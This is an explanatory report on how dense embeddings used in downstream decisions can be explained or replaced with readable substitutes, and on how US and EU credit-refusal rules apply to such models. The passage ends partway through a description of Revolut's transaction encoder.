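# Explaining and replacing dense embeddings in downstream use

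## Dense embeddings and the tests for an explanation of them

A dense embedding is a list of numbers, most of them non-zero, that a trained model called the encoder produces to represent an input, such as a sentence, an X-ray, a customer's payment history or a patch of farmland. A second model, the downstream model, takes the list as input and returns a score, a ranking or a decision. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, which is a problem when someone needs the reasons for a decision. A bank customer may want to know why a loan application failed, and United States law requires the lender to give specific reasons, but the downstream model worked from a few hundred or a few thousand unlabelled numbers.

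Researchers have tried both to explain dense embeddings and to replace them with something readable. An interpretable substitute is a representation with readable parts that serves either purpose. A person can find a substitute clear and still learn nothing true about the downstream decision. Only a test can show whether the substitute explains that decision correctly, and researchers use "faithfulness" for several quite different tests.

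### From an input to a decision

A text encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The layers of the network then adjust each token's vector based on the others. A last step combines the token vectors into a single vector whose length does not depend on the length of the text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) mentions averaging the token vectors or taking the maximum in each dimension. Google's encoder in *Gemini Embedding* (2025) averages them, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix to produce a vector of the chosen length.

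Encoders for recommendation learn from user behaviour. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses linear models in which training gives every item a vector. A user's vector is the sum of the vectors of the items the user has consumed, and its dot product with an item's vector approximates the user's recorded interaction with that item. Training of this kind optimises the combined effect of the numbers in a vector, without pushing any single number to represent something.

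The simplest downstream model is a linear score, which multiplies each number in the embedding e by a weight and adds up the products: w·e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, usually with a constant added. A threshold on the score turns it into a decision. Search engines and recommenders more often compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

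One vector often serves many tasks. *Gemini Embedding* is meant for retrieval, clustering, classification and ranking, and the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) adds the use of embeddings as ready-made features for other models. This is attractive because one team can train an expensive encoder once and other teams can fit small models to its output. But the people who train the encoder may not know which decisions will depend on it, and the same vector can count for an applicant in one downstream model and against them in another, because each model has its own weights. Explaining a decision therefore requires knowing how the downstream model weights the vector, as well as what the vector contains.

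### Why a coordinate need not mean anything

One can read a linear score coordinate by coordinate, like a credit scorecard. If e = (3, 4) and w = (0.2, −0.1), the first coordinate contributes +0.6 and the second contributes −0.4, so the score is 0.2. On this reading, the first coordinate appears to raise the score and the second appears to lower it.

Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the embedding to (−0.71, 4.95) and the weights to (0.21, 0.07), to two decimals. The contributions become −0.15 and +0.35. The score is still 0.2, but the first number now lowers it and the second raises it.

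The same holds for any angle and any number of dimensions. For any rotation matrix Q, (Qw)·(Qe) = wᵀQᵀQe = w·e, because QᵀQ is the identity. Rotating every embedding and the weights together therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, so the predictions give no reason to prefer one set of axes. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves this for learned embeddings of categories and concludes that interpretation should focus on predictive performance and structural relationships, not coordinate values. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that the same freedom exists inside a network, where a linear layer can undo a rotation of the layer before it. Statisticians met the problem long ago in factor analysis. According to *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), a study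 of a model that embeds images and texts in one space, they chose a rotation that makes the factors easy to interpret.

Rotating embeddings doesn't change their cosine similarity, since it preserves lengths and angles, but stretching them can. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cosine 0. If we divide the second coordinate of every item by ten and multiply the second coordinate of every user by ten, all the dot products between users and items stay the same, but the cosine between the two items rises to 0.98. Steck and colleagues show that one common way of penalising large weights during training allows this kind of rescaling, and that an extreme but permitted choice of scale makes every item similar only to itself. Another common penalty prevents the rescaling. So a similarity score can also be an accident of training, though it isn't always.

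The rotation argument holds only if something downstream can absorb the rotation. A network that treats coordinates one at a time, for instance by setting every negative value to zero, cannot absorb it, so its axes are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this a "privileged basis" but warns that features often fail to line up with the axes even so. Engineers can also break the symmetry on purpose with Matryoshka training, in which the first coordinate alone must do the task as well as it can, then the first two, and so on. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that, for linear models, this recovers the ordered principal directions of the data. In a small non-linear classifier of handwritten digits, the typical size of a coordinate tracked how well that coordinate alone separated the digits, with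 a rank correlation of 0.956.

The limit that matters most in practice is that coordinates are fixed once a supplier freezes an encoder and publishes its vectors, and those coordinates can correlate with real properties. Google's AlphaEarth embeddings describe each place with 64 numbers. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) builds on results from Rahman, who used about 12.1 million of these vectors and 26 environmental variables and found that individual dimensions correlate with identifiable properties of the land surface. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) also reports recurring associations, but treats them as statistical rather than as proof that a dimension has a meaning of its own. That caution seems right, because the correlations are facts about one release, and a retrained encoder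 could do the same job with the information spread over different coordinates.

### Who asks, and what for

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) sorts the users of explanations into five groups: developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers and "impacted users", the people whom a model's output affects. The paper covers tabular data and sets aside images and text, but its example of an unreadable feature also describes every coordinate of an embedding. The example is a variable called x12, which has predictive power and suits the model but has none of the properties that make a feature readable to a person outside the project.

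A developer whose model fails on some class of inputs needs to find the part of the representation responsible and check whether a repair works. Developers can tolerate a messy explanation while they do this, and theorists, who want to know how such models work in general, can tolerate an even messier one.

Plain wording does not guarantee that an explanation will help a decision maker judge whether to follow a score in a particular case. Zytek and colleagues showed child-welfare screeners how much each feature contributed to a risk score from 1 to 20. The model was a linear regression, which is about as transparent as models get, and people had written its 400-odd features by hand in ordinary language. Most of the confusion still came from the features. One expert could not see why missing dates of birth for two parents should lower the estimated risk.

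People affected by a decision need to be able to contest it, and sometimes to correct the record behind it. Contesting a decision requires reasons that are true of one's own case. Correcting the record also requires a way to trace a reason back to a particular entry in the data, which Zytek and colleagues discuss as "trackability". For example, a customer can show that a bank recorded a payment twice, but not that coordinate 212 of an embedding is wrong.

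The taxonomy should also include auditors, such as regulators, internal reviewers and outside examiners. The closest existing group is ethicists, who care about fairness and accountability, but auditors have the narrower job of verifying other people's explanations across many cases without taking the developer's word for it. To do this, they need access to the original vectors and the downstream model as well as the readable version.

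The evidence for this account of needs comes mostly from experience on five projects. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability directly in a user study.

### Trace, decompose or replace

One response is to keep the vector and trace the output back to the words, pixels or transactions in the raw input that moved the score. This takes some care for a similarity score, which depends on two inputs at once. Opitz and colleagues describe a method that assigns a contribution to each pair of tokens, one from each text. The contributions sum exactly to the similarity if the developer fine-tunes the encoder for the purpose, and approximately otherwise. Tracing suits a person who wants to correct a record, because it leads back to the record itself. It shows which part of the input mattered, but not which property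 of that part the encoder picked up.

A second response is to decompose the vector into features, which are readable units such as a topic or a visual concept, and to explain the score using those features. The original encoder and downstream model can be kept.

The third replaces the vector at its source. A team might have a language model answer a fixed list of yes/no questions about each text and use the answers as the embedding. The downstream model then works directly from readable values, so explaining its decisions doesn't require translating a vector. But accuracy may suffer. Opitz and colleagues judge that question-and-answer embeddings do not yet fully match the best ordinary ones, probably because a generally useful set of questions is hard to find. A named value can also carry more information than its name describes, a problem known as leakage.

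### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Decomposition has to look for directions in the space, since a single concept usually touches many coordinates and a single coordinate serves many concepts. The commonest tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Write e for an embedding of d numbers and z for its code of n numbers, with n much larger than d. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are:

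z = TopK(A(e − b))

ê = Dz + b

loss = ‖e − ê‖²

The matrix A has one row per dictionary entry and computes how strongly e matches each entry. TopK, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the embedding space, so the rebuilt vector ê is a constant b plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts A, D and b to make the loss small over many embeddings. Older SAEs let any number of entries be active and add a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, on the sum of the code's magnitudes, which also shrinks the values of entries that should be active. In BatchTopK, a recent variant that *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies to satellite data, k is the average number of active entries per input over a batch.

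*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. Each embedding is a vector of 1,536 numbers. The smallest of the paper's three main SAEs has 3,072 features, 16 of which are active for any one abstract.

With a linear downstream model the code splits up the score:

w·e = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r

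Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and r = e − ê is the residual, the part of the vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. Each term is a dot product or a multiple of one, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change its value. Unlike the split by coordinate, the split by feature therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

It is still partly arbitrary, because another training run may find a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly trained SAEs on activations, the vectors inside a language model, from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second run. GPT-2 is a bad case in which one direction dominates the vectors. In two models where one direction was less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred.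 The last term, w·r, also matters because it can hold part of the score that no feature explains.

A linear probe tests only whether a vector contains a given piece of information. The investigator collects embeddings with known labels, say the age group of each customer, and trains a simple classifier p = σ(v·e + c) to predict the label, where σ converts the result into a probability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for classifiers that take a network's layers as input without affecting its training. If a probe does well on new examples, the information is usually there in a form that a linear model can use. If it does badly, the information may be absent or in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. A probe can also succeed merely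 by exploiting the format of the task, a failure that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites from earlier work.

Even when a probe succeeds because the information is in the embedding, the downstream model may not use that information. Suppose the second number of an embedding is a customer's age and w = (1, 0). A probe recovers age perfectly, but age has no influence on the score. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and its reverse in trained image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but overwriting those vectors had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly even though the vectors influenced the answer.

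### Five tests, and how they part

| Test | What it asks | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How closely can one rebuild the original vector from the substitute? | Share of variance explained |
| Task retention | How much of the original's accuracy remains when a downstream model trains on the substitute? | Ratio of the two accuracies |
| Decision agreement | How often do the original and the substitute lead to the same decision on the same individual case? | Share of cases with the same outcome |
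| Intervention | Does changing a feature change the downstream output in the way its description predicts? | Direction and size of the change |
| Claim truth | Is each separate statement in an explanation true of the vector it describes? | A check of every statement |

Suppose a substitute rebuilds the vector (10, 1) as (10, 0). The squared length falls from 101 to 100, so 99% of it is kept. But if the downstream model approves an application only when the second number exceeds 0.5, it will approve the application given the original vector and refuse it given the rebuilt one. The same reversal occurs under any rule whose outcome depends on whether the second number is 1 or 0.

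Something close to this happens in real models. The usual reconstruction score is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, where that fraction is the mean of ‖e − ê‖² divided by the mean squared distance of the embeddings from their average. Directions with large variance dominate the score. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on it that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share s of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the fraction unexplained in the remaining directions is about 1/(1 − s) times the reported fraction, in this case about 890 times. Whether that error harms a decision depends on which directions the decision uses, and the reconstruction score doesn't measure that.

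An SAE can also reconstruct embeddings well when they contain little useful information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) includes a baseline encoder with random weights. The SAEs for this baseline explained between 59% and 92% of the variance, similar to the range for the two trained encoders. On anatomy recognition, however, the baseline reached an AUC of only 0.606 to 0.651, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained encoders' dense vectors had AUCs of 0.907 and 0.912, and their best sparse codes retained 90.2% and 93.0% of that performance.

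Task retention compares totals, so it can miss disagreements on individual cases. Suppose the original model and its substitute each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right but err on different people. Retention is 100%, yet the two models disagree on 20 cases. A bank's risk department might not mind. But for an applicant among those 20, the substitute's explanation is for a decision the original model did not make, so decision agreement is the test that matters to that applicant.

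The choice of baseline can also make a substitute look better than it is. Gao and colleagues fed the vectors rebuilt by a 16-million-feature SAE back into GPT-4 without retraining GPT-4, a test that falls between task retention and decision agreement. Relative to replacing the vectors with zeros, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeros do so much damage that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. In absolute terms, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

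High agreement on past cases does not show that the named features produced the decisions. If income and postcode are correlated in the data, a substitute that relies on income may agree with a model that uses only postcode. To find out which feature the model uses, a tester can raise income alone and see whether the model's score changes. With an SAE, the tester adds an amount δ to the code of feature i, which changes the rebuilt vector by δdᵢ and a linear score by δ(w·dᵢ). The algebra determines the size of these changes, so the test is whether someone could have predicted the change in score from the feature's description. O'Neill and colleagues used such interventions to steer a search engine towards or away from a topic.

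A large effect is weak evidence for a description that did not predict it. In four of the language models that Delisle and Tan studied, deleting a top feature badly harmed the predictions, but removing only the part of that feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the harm. They interpret this as a sign that several features had been cancelling one another's side effects and that the deletion disrupted this cancellation.

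Claim truth is whether what an explanation says is true of the vector it explains. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every occurrence of "stop" scored high because the scoring method mostly rewarded catching active cases and gave little weight to whether the explanation also caught inactive ones. O'Neill and colleagues guarded against this by giving a second language model each feature's label with three abstracts that activated the feature and three that did not. The median correlation between the model's guesses about which abstracts activated the feature and the truth was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE, and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. These are respectable figures for labels in general, but an applicant who disputes one sentence of an explanation, or an auditor who has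 to sign off on it, needs to know whether that sentence is true of that vector, which a median over thousands of features cannot show.

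## What the law requires when credit is refused

When a lender in the United States refuses credit, the applicant has a legal right to know the reasons. This right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011. In the European Union, the nearest equivalent is a right of access under data protection law. Neither set of rules mentions embeddings, so applying the rules to embeddings takes some interpretation.

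### The principal reasons for a refusal

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires it to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on that section, the lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help. It also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

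If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons must also "relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example.

The commentary also describes how a lender can pick the reasons from a scorecard. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average 25 points for length of residence and 35 for income, and the refused applicant has 10 and 30. The shortfall is 15 points on residence and 5 on income, so residence is the first reason. The lender may instead use the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

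A lender could run this calculation on an embedding. With a linear downstream model, the points for coordinate i are wᵢeᵢ, and the calculation returns the coordinates with the largest shortfalls. The notice might then give "coordinate 212" as the principal reason for the refusal. The system did score this coordinate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. Rotating the embeddings and the weights together also leaves every score unchanged, so two models that refuse the same people could produce different lists of coordinates.

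An applicant can understand "frequent overdrafts" as a reason for refusal, check it against bank statements and perhaps act on it. But if the lender fed a transaction history into an encoder and scored the resulting vector, overdraft frequency was never an input to the downstream model and may never have been calculated.

The commentary allows a lender to give "age of automobile" as a reason even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. This example seems to be a weak defence for giving an embedding coordinate as a reason, because it is unclear what the coordinate itself represents. The owner of an old car knows what the factor is and can correct the lender if it has the wrong year.

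A better reading treats the encoder and the downstream model as one scoring system that takes transactions, including overdrafts, as input and produces the vector as an intermediate step. The commentary on credit reports supports this by analogy. A lender that refuses someone because a credit report shows delinquent debts must name those debts as the reason, not just disclose that it used a credit report. By the same logic, citing "your transaction profile" would not be enough, and the notice should name what in the transactions counted against the applicant. But none of the comments deals with a learned vector, so this is an interpretation and not settled law.

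On this reading, a lender may give "frequent overdrafts" as a reason, but only if it is true, because the commentary requires reasons to "accurately describe" the factors that the lender considered or scored. The overdrafts must have lowered this applicant's score by enough to count as a principal reason. Showing that a linear probe can recover overdraft frequency from the vector is not enough. Of the five tests, the reason has to pass the intervention test and the claim truth test for this applicant's own vector.

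The ban on leaving out a principal reason creates a further difficulty for explanations that use features. Suppose a lender decomposes its embeddings with an SAE, and a refused applicant scored 30 points below the average of those who only just passed. Frequent overdrafts account for 8 of the missing points, irregular income for 5, a short account history for 3, and the residual, which no feature describes, for the other 14. A notice that lists the three named reasons could be accurate and still leave out the largest cause of the refusal, even if the SAE has a good reconstruction score.

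A lender that adds a loan officer's review may still have to explain the score. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the score left the application in a grey area and the officer then refused it, the notice must include reasons from both stages. The lender can give the officer's more readable reasons alone only if the applicant passed the scoring stage.

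### What the CFPB asked of complex models

For a time the CFPB had guidance specifically on complex models. Its circular 2022-03, from May 2022, stated that lenders owe the same notice whatever technology they use, including "black-box" models that they may not understand well enough to explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) built on that position by addressing how specific the reasons must be. A lender did not comply if it ticked the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms when that item wasn't the factor it had used.

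According to the circular, a lender whose model rejected an applicant because of their profession probably could not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if the lender saw profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice would likely have to name details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used merchants such as pawn shops and night clubs.

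These examples are close to what an embedding of card transactions contains, and they set a demanding standard. An SAE feature labeled "retail spending pattern" would probably not have met it. A lender would have needed features about as specific as "payments to pawn shops", and evidence that the labels were right.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency also withdrew its 2022 opinion on how the notice duty applies to changes in existing accounts that day. The withdrawals did not change the legal duty, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own. The Act, the regulation and the commentary set out the rule, and they remain. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules, has a copy of the regulation that it checked on 24 August 2026. That copy still includes the comment that ticking "the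 closest identifiable factor listed" does not satisfy the duty. It also includes the example that a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

A lender that gives "purchasing history" as its reason for refusing credit today runs much the same legal risk as in 2024. But lenders no longer have a CFPB circular describing that risk, and an applicant who challenges the notice can no longer cite one as the agency's current view.

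### The amendments of April 2026

The CFPB then amended Regulation B. According to the summary in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The notice duty isn't among these subjects. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, lists the same three subjects and confirms that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Venable's review, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), also lists no change to refusal notices.

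The amendments may still make the notices matter more. Under the old "effects test", a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not allow such claims. Venable points out that ECOA still allows claims about neutral variables that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Other laws still cover mortgages and lending in many large states. Venable also expects some lenders outside the mortgage market to experiment more with alternative data and machine learning. An embedding can contain a protected characteristic even if no input names it, which makes a stand-in hard to spot. If fewer lenders test for unequal effects, an accurate refusal notice will be one of the few ways people outside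 the bank can notice a problem.

Two lawsuits could undo the amendments. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in May 2026 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written argument runs until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Both suits concern the three changes, so neither should affect the duty to give reasons.

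### Evidence for a bank's own reviewers

Separately from the rules on notices to refused applicants, bank supervisors issue guidance for validators, whom banks employ to check whether a model works before relying on it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced their earlier guidance, SR 11-7, which the first two had issued in 2011 and the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

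Validation includes a review of "conceptual soundness", in which reviewers examine and document the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For some models, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. Embeddings are an obvious case, since no theory predicts what a given coordinate should contain. A bank could therefore submit an SAE or a readable substitute as evidence. But the guidance names no measure and sets no threshold, so a bank could report that its SAE explains 99% of the variance without addressing whether the explained part drives the decisions.

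Validators also compare a model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. This tests the accuracy of the score but not of the explanation.

A bank that buys an encoder may never see its code or training data. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the supplier's model, including its design, development data and performance, and keep monitoring its results. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would give more weight to each bank's own assessment of the risks its suppliers pose.

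Other passages are particularly relevant to shared encoders, though they do not mention them. Under these passages, banks should consider extra analysis when they extend a model beyond its original purpose, and should look for risks that arise when several models rely on the same data or methods. Both concerns arise if a bank trains an encoder to detect fraud and then also uses its vectors for marketing and lending. An error in the encoder would affect all three uses, and validators who each reviewed only one downstream model could miss it.

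The guidance is not enforceable. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, expresses doubt that the "guidance" label will make much difference. It notes that SR 11-7 was also called guidance, yet the GAO found it to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

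### Whether the guidance covers an encoder

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which acts with some autonomy, but covers other AI models. It doesn't define either excluded category or mention encoders, so whether it covers a pretrained encoder that only outputs vectors is a matter of interpretation.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative "method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. An embedding alone is arguably not an estimate, but the encoder and a downstream model that turns the embedding into a probability of default together form a system that produces one. The encoder writes no text and takes no actions. The most natural reading is therefore that the guidance covers the encoder as part of the credit model, and that a bank should validate the two together.

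A supervisor might still classify a text encoder as generative AI, because developers build many encoders from language models that generate text. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also described the guidance more narrowly than its text does. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, she said that it applies to traditional models and "basic AI applications", and a large pretrained network isn't obviously basic. The agencies' joint text seems a better guide than a summary in a speech, and it covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Even a bank that takes the narrower view would have to choose suitable controls for the encoder, because the guidance leaves tools outside its scope to the bank's own governance.

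The agencies have said they will consult on such matters. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular. On 12 June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as a plan, and there is no public sign that the agencies have issued it since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a separate FDIC request about examinations of banks' information technology.

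On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements. It covers questions such as what a system may access, which decisions need human approval and how to reverse a harmful action. These questions have little bearing on whether anyone can explain a vector.

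### A ten-euro phone contract in Austria

The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified only as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK invoked Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

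Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide the information. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at the score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

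CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also called for a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

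The court also saw clear signs that the company's account was false. The information CK received showed very good credit standing, but her actual profile indicated that she could not pay €10 a month. If the account was false, the company had explained one calculation while the operator had acted on the result of another. The same can happen when a bank explains an embedding model through a readable substitute that gives a different result for the customer.

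The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The company must provide the explanation even if the calculation is complex.

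A company using an embedding could not have met this requirement simply by sending CK her vector, the weights and the encoder's parameters, because the Court found that kind of formula insufficient. The Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. This helps little when an encoder reads an entire transaction history, because the accurate answer may be that the system used all of it.

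The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an account of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This route is more promising because a company can provide such an account without assigning a meaning to any coordinate. For example, it can remove three overdrafts from an applicant's record, encode the record again and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Keeping the edited record realistic is difficult, because removing an overdraft also changes the balances and fees around it. Changing an SAE feature inside the vector is easier, but the result may not correspond to any possible customer history. It also isn't clear that such an edit changes "personal data" in the Court's sense.

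The Court also said that if the referring court confirms the mismatch between the two credit assessments, the company must explain why the actual profile differed from the result it gave CK, and CK can obtain the actual profile through her right of access. By the same reasoning, a lender that uses a substitute model to explain its decisions would probably have to explain any case where the substitute and the original model disagree.

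The Court held that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case to decide how much the applicant may see. It also found that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A supplier may therefore be able to keep its encoder secret from the applicant, but not necessarily from everyone who could check the explanation.

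### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including creditworthiness assessments. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR would normally still govern a fully automated refusal.

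The date when Article 86 starts to apply has become less clear. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so a borrower may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

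### Reasons, grounds to contest, and evidence

These texts call for different things, and an explanation that satisfies one may be of little use under another.

| Text | Who receives it | What it calls for | Most relevant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | The specific principal reasons, with none left out | Intervention, claim truth |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person concerned | An intelligible account of the logic actually applied, which the person can use to contest the decision | Decision agreement, intervention, claim truth |
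| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decision agreement, claim truth |
| SR 26-2 | The bank's validators | Evidence that the model is sound and performs as expected | Task retention, intervention |

The last column is an interpretation, since none of the texts specifies a test. The requirements differ mainly in whether they concern single cases or whole populations. A validator can reasonably accept a substitute that agrees with the original model on 97% of applications if the bank knows where the two disagree. But Regulation B and the GDPR do not excuse a false explanation to an applicant in the other 3% just because the method is usually right.

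## Vectors that summarise a customer's behaviour

Banks usually summarise a customer's transactions using features that an analyst defines by hand, such as the number of overdrafts in the past six months. A credit model then scores these features. Two digital banks have published encoders that learn to summarise the transactions as a vector. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents Revolut's encoder and tests it on credit scoring and several other tasks. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar encoder from the Brazilian bank Nubank and tests it on recommending financial products. A lender that refuses someone because of such a vector must still give that person reasons, and neither encoder comes with a way to find them.

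### From transactions to a vector

PRAGMA takes a stream of events as input, including card payments, transfers, trades, activity in the bank's app and messages from the bank. It also takes a customer profile with details such as plan, region and balance bracket. It represents each detail of an event as a key, a value and a time. It sorts amounts into percentile brackets, gives each common category one token, and splits free text, such as a payment description, into several tokens.

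One network condenses the customer's profile into a vector, and another condenses each event into its own vector. A third network then adjusts each vector using the others and the time between events. The customer's embedding is the third network's output at the profile's position, at the last event's position, or both together. The largest of the three versions has a billion parameters, and each of its outputs is 1,024 numbers long.

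Revolut trained PRAGMA by hiding parts of each history and having the network predict them. The hidden part could be a single token, a whole event or every value of one key. This needs no labelled data, so Revolut could use 26 million customer records from 111 countries, with 24 billion events over 25 months. Revolut adds the credit task, predicting default, only after this training. It either freezes the encoder and fits a linear model to its vectors, or fine-tunes the encoder through a set of weights amounting to 2–4% of its size.

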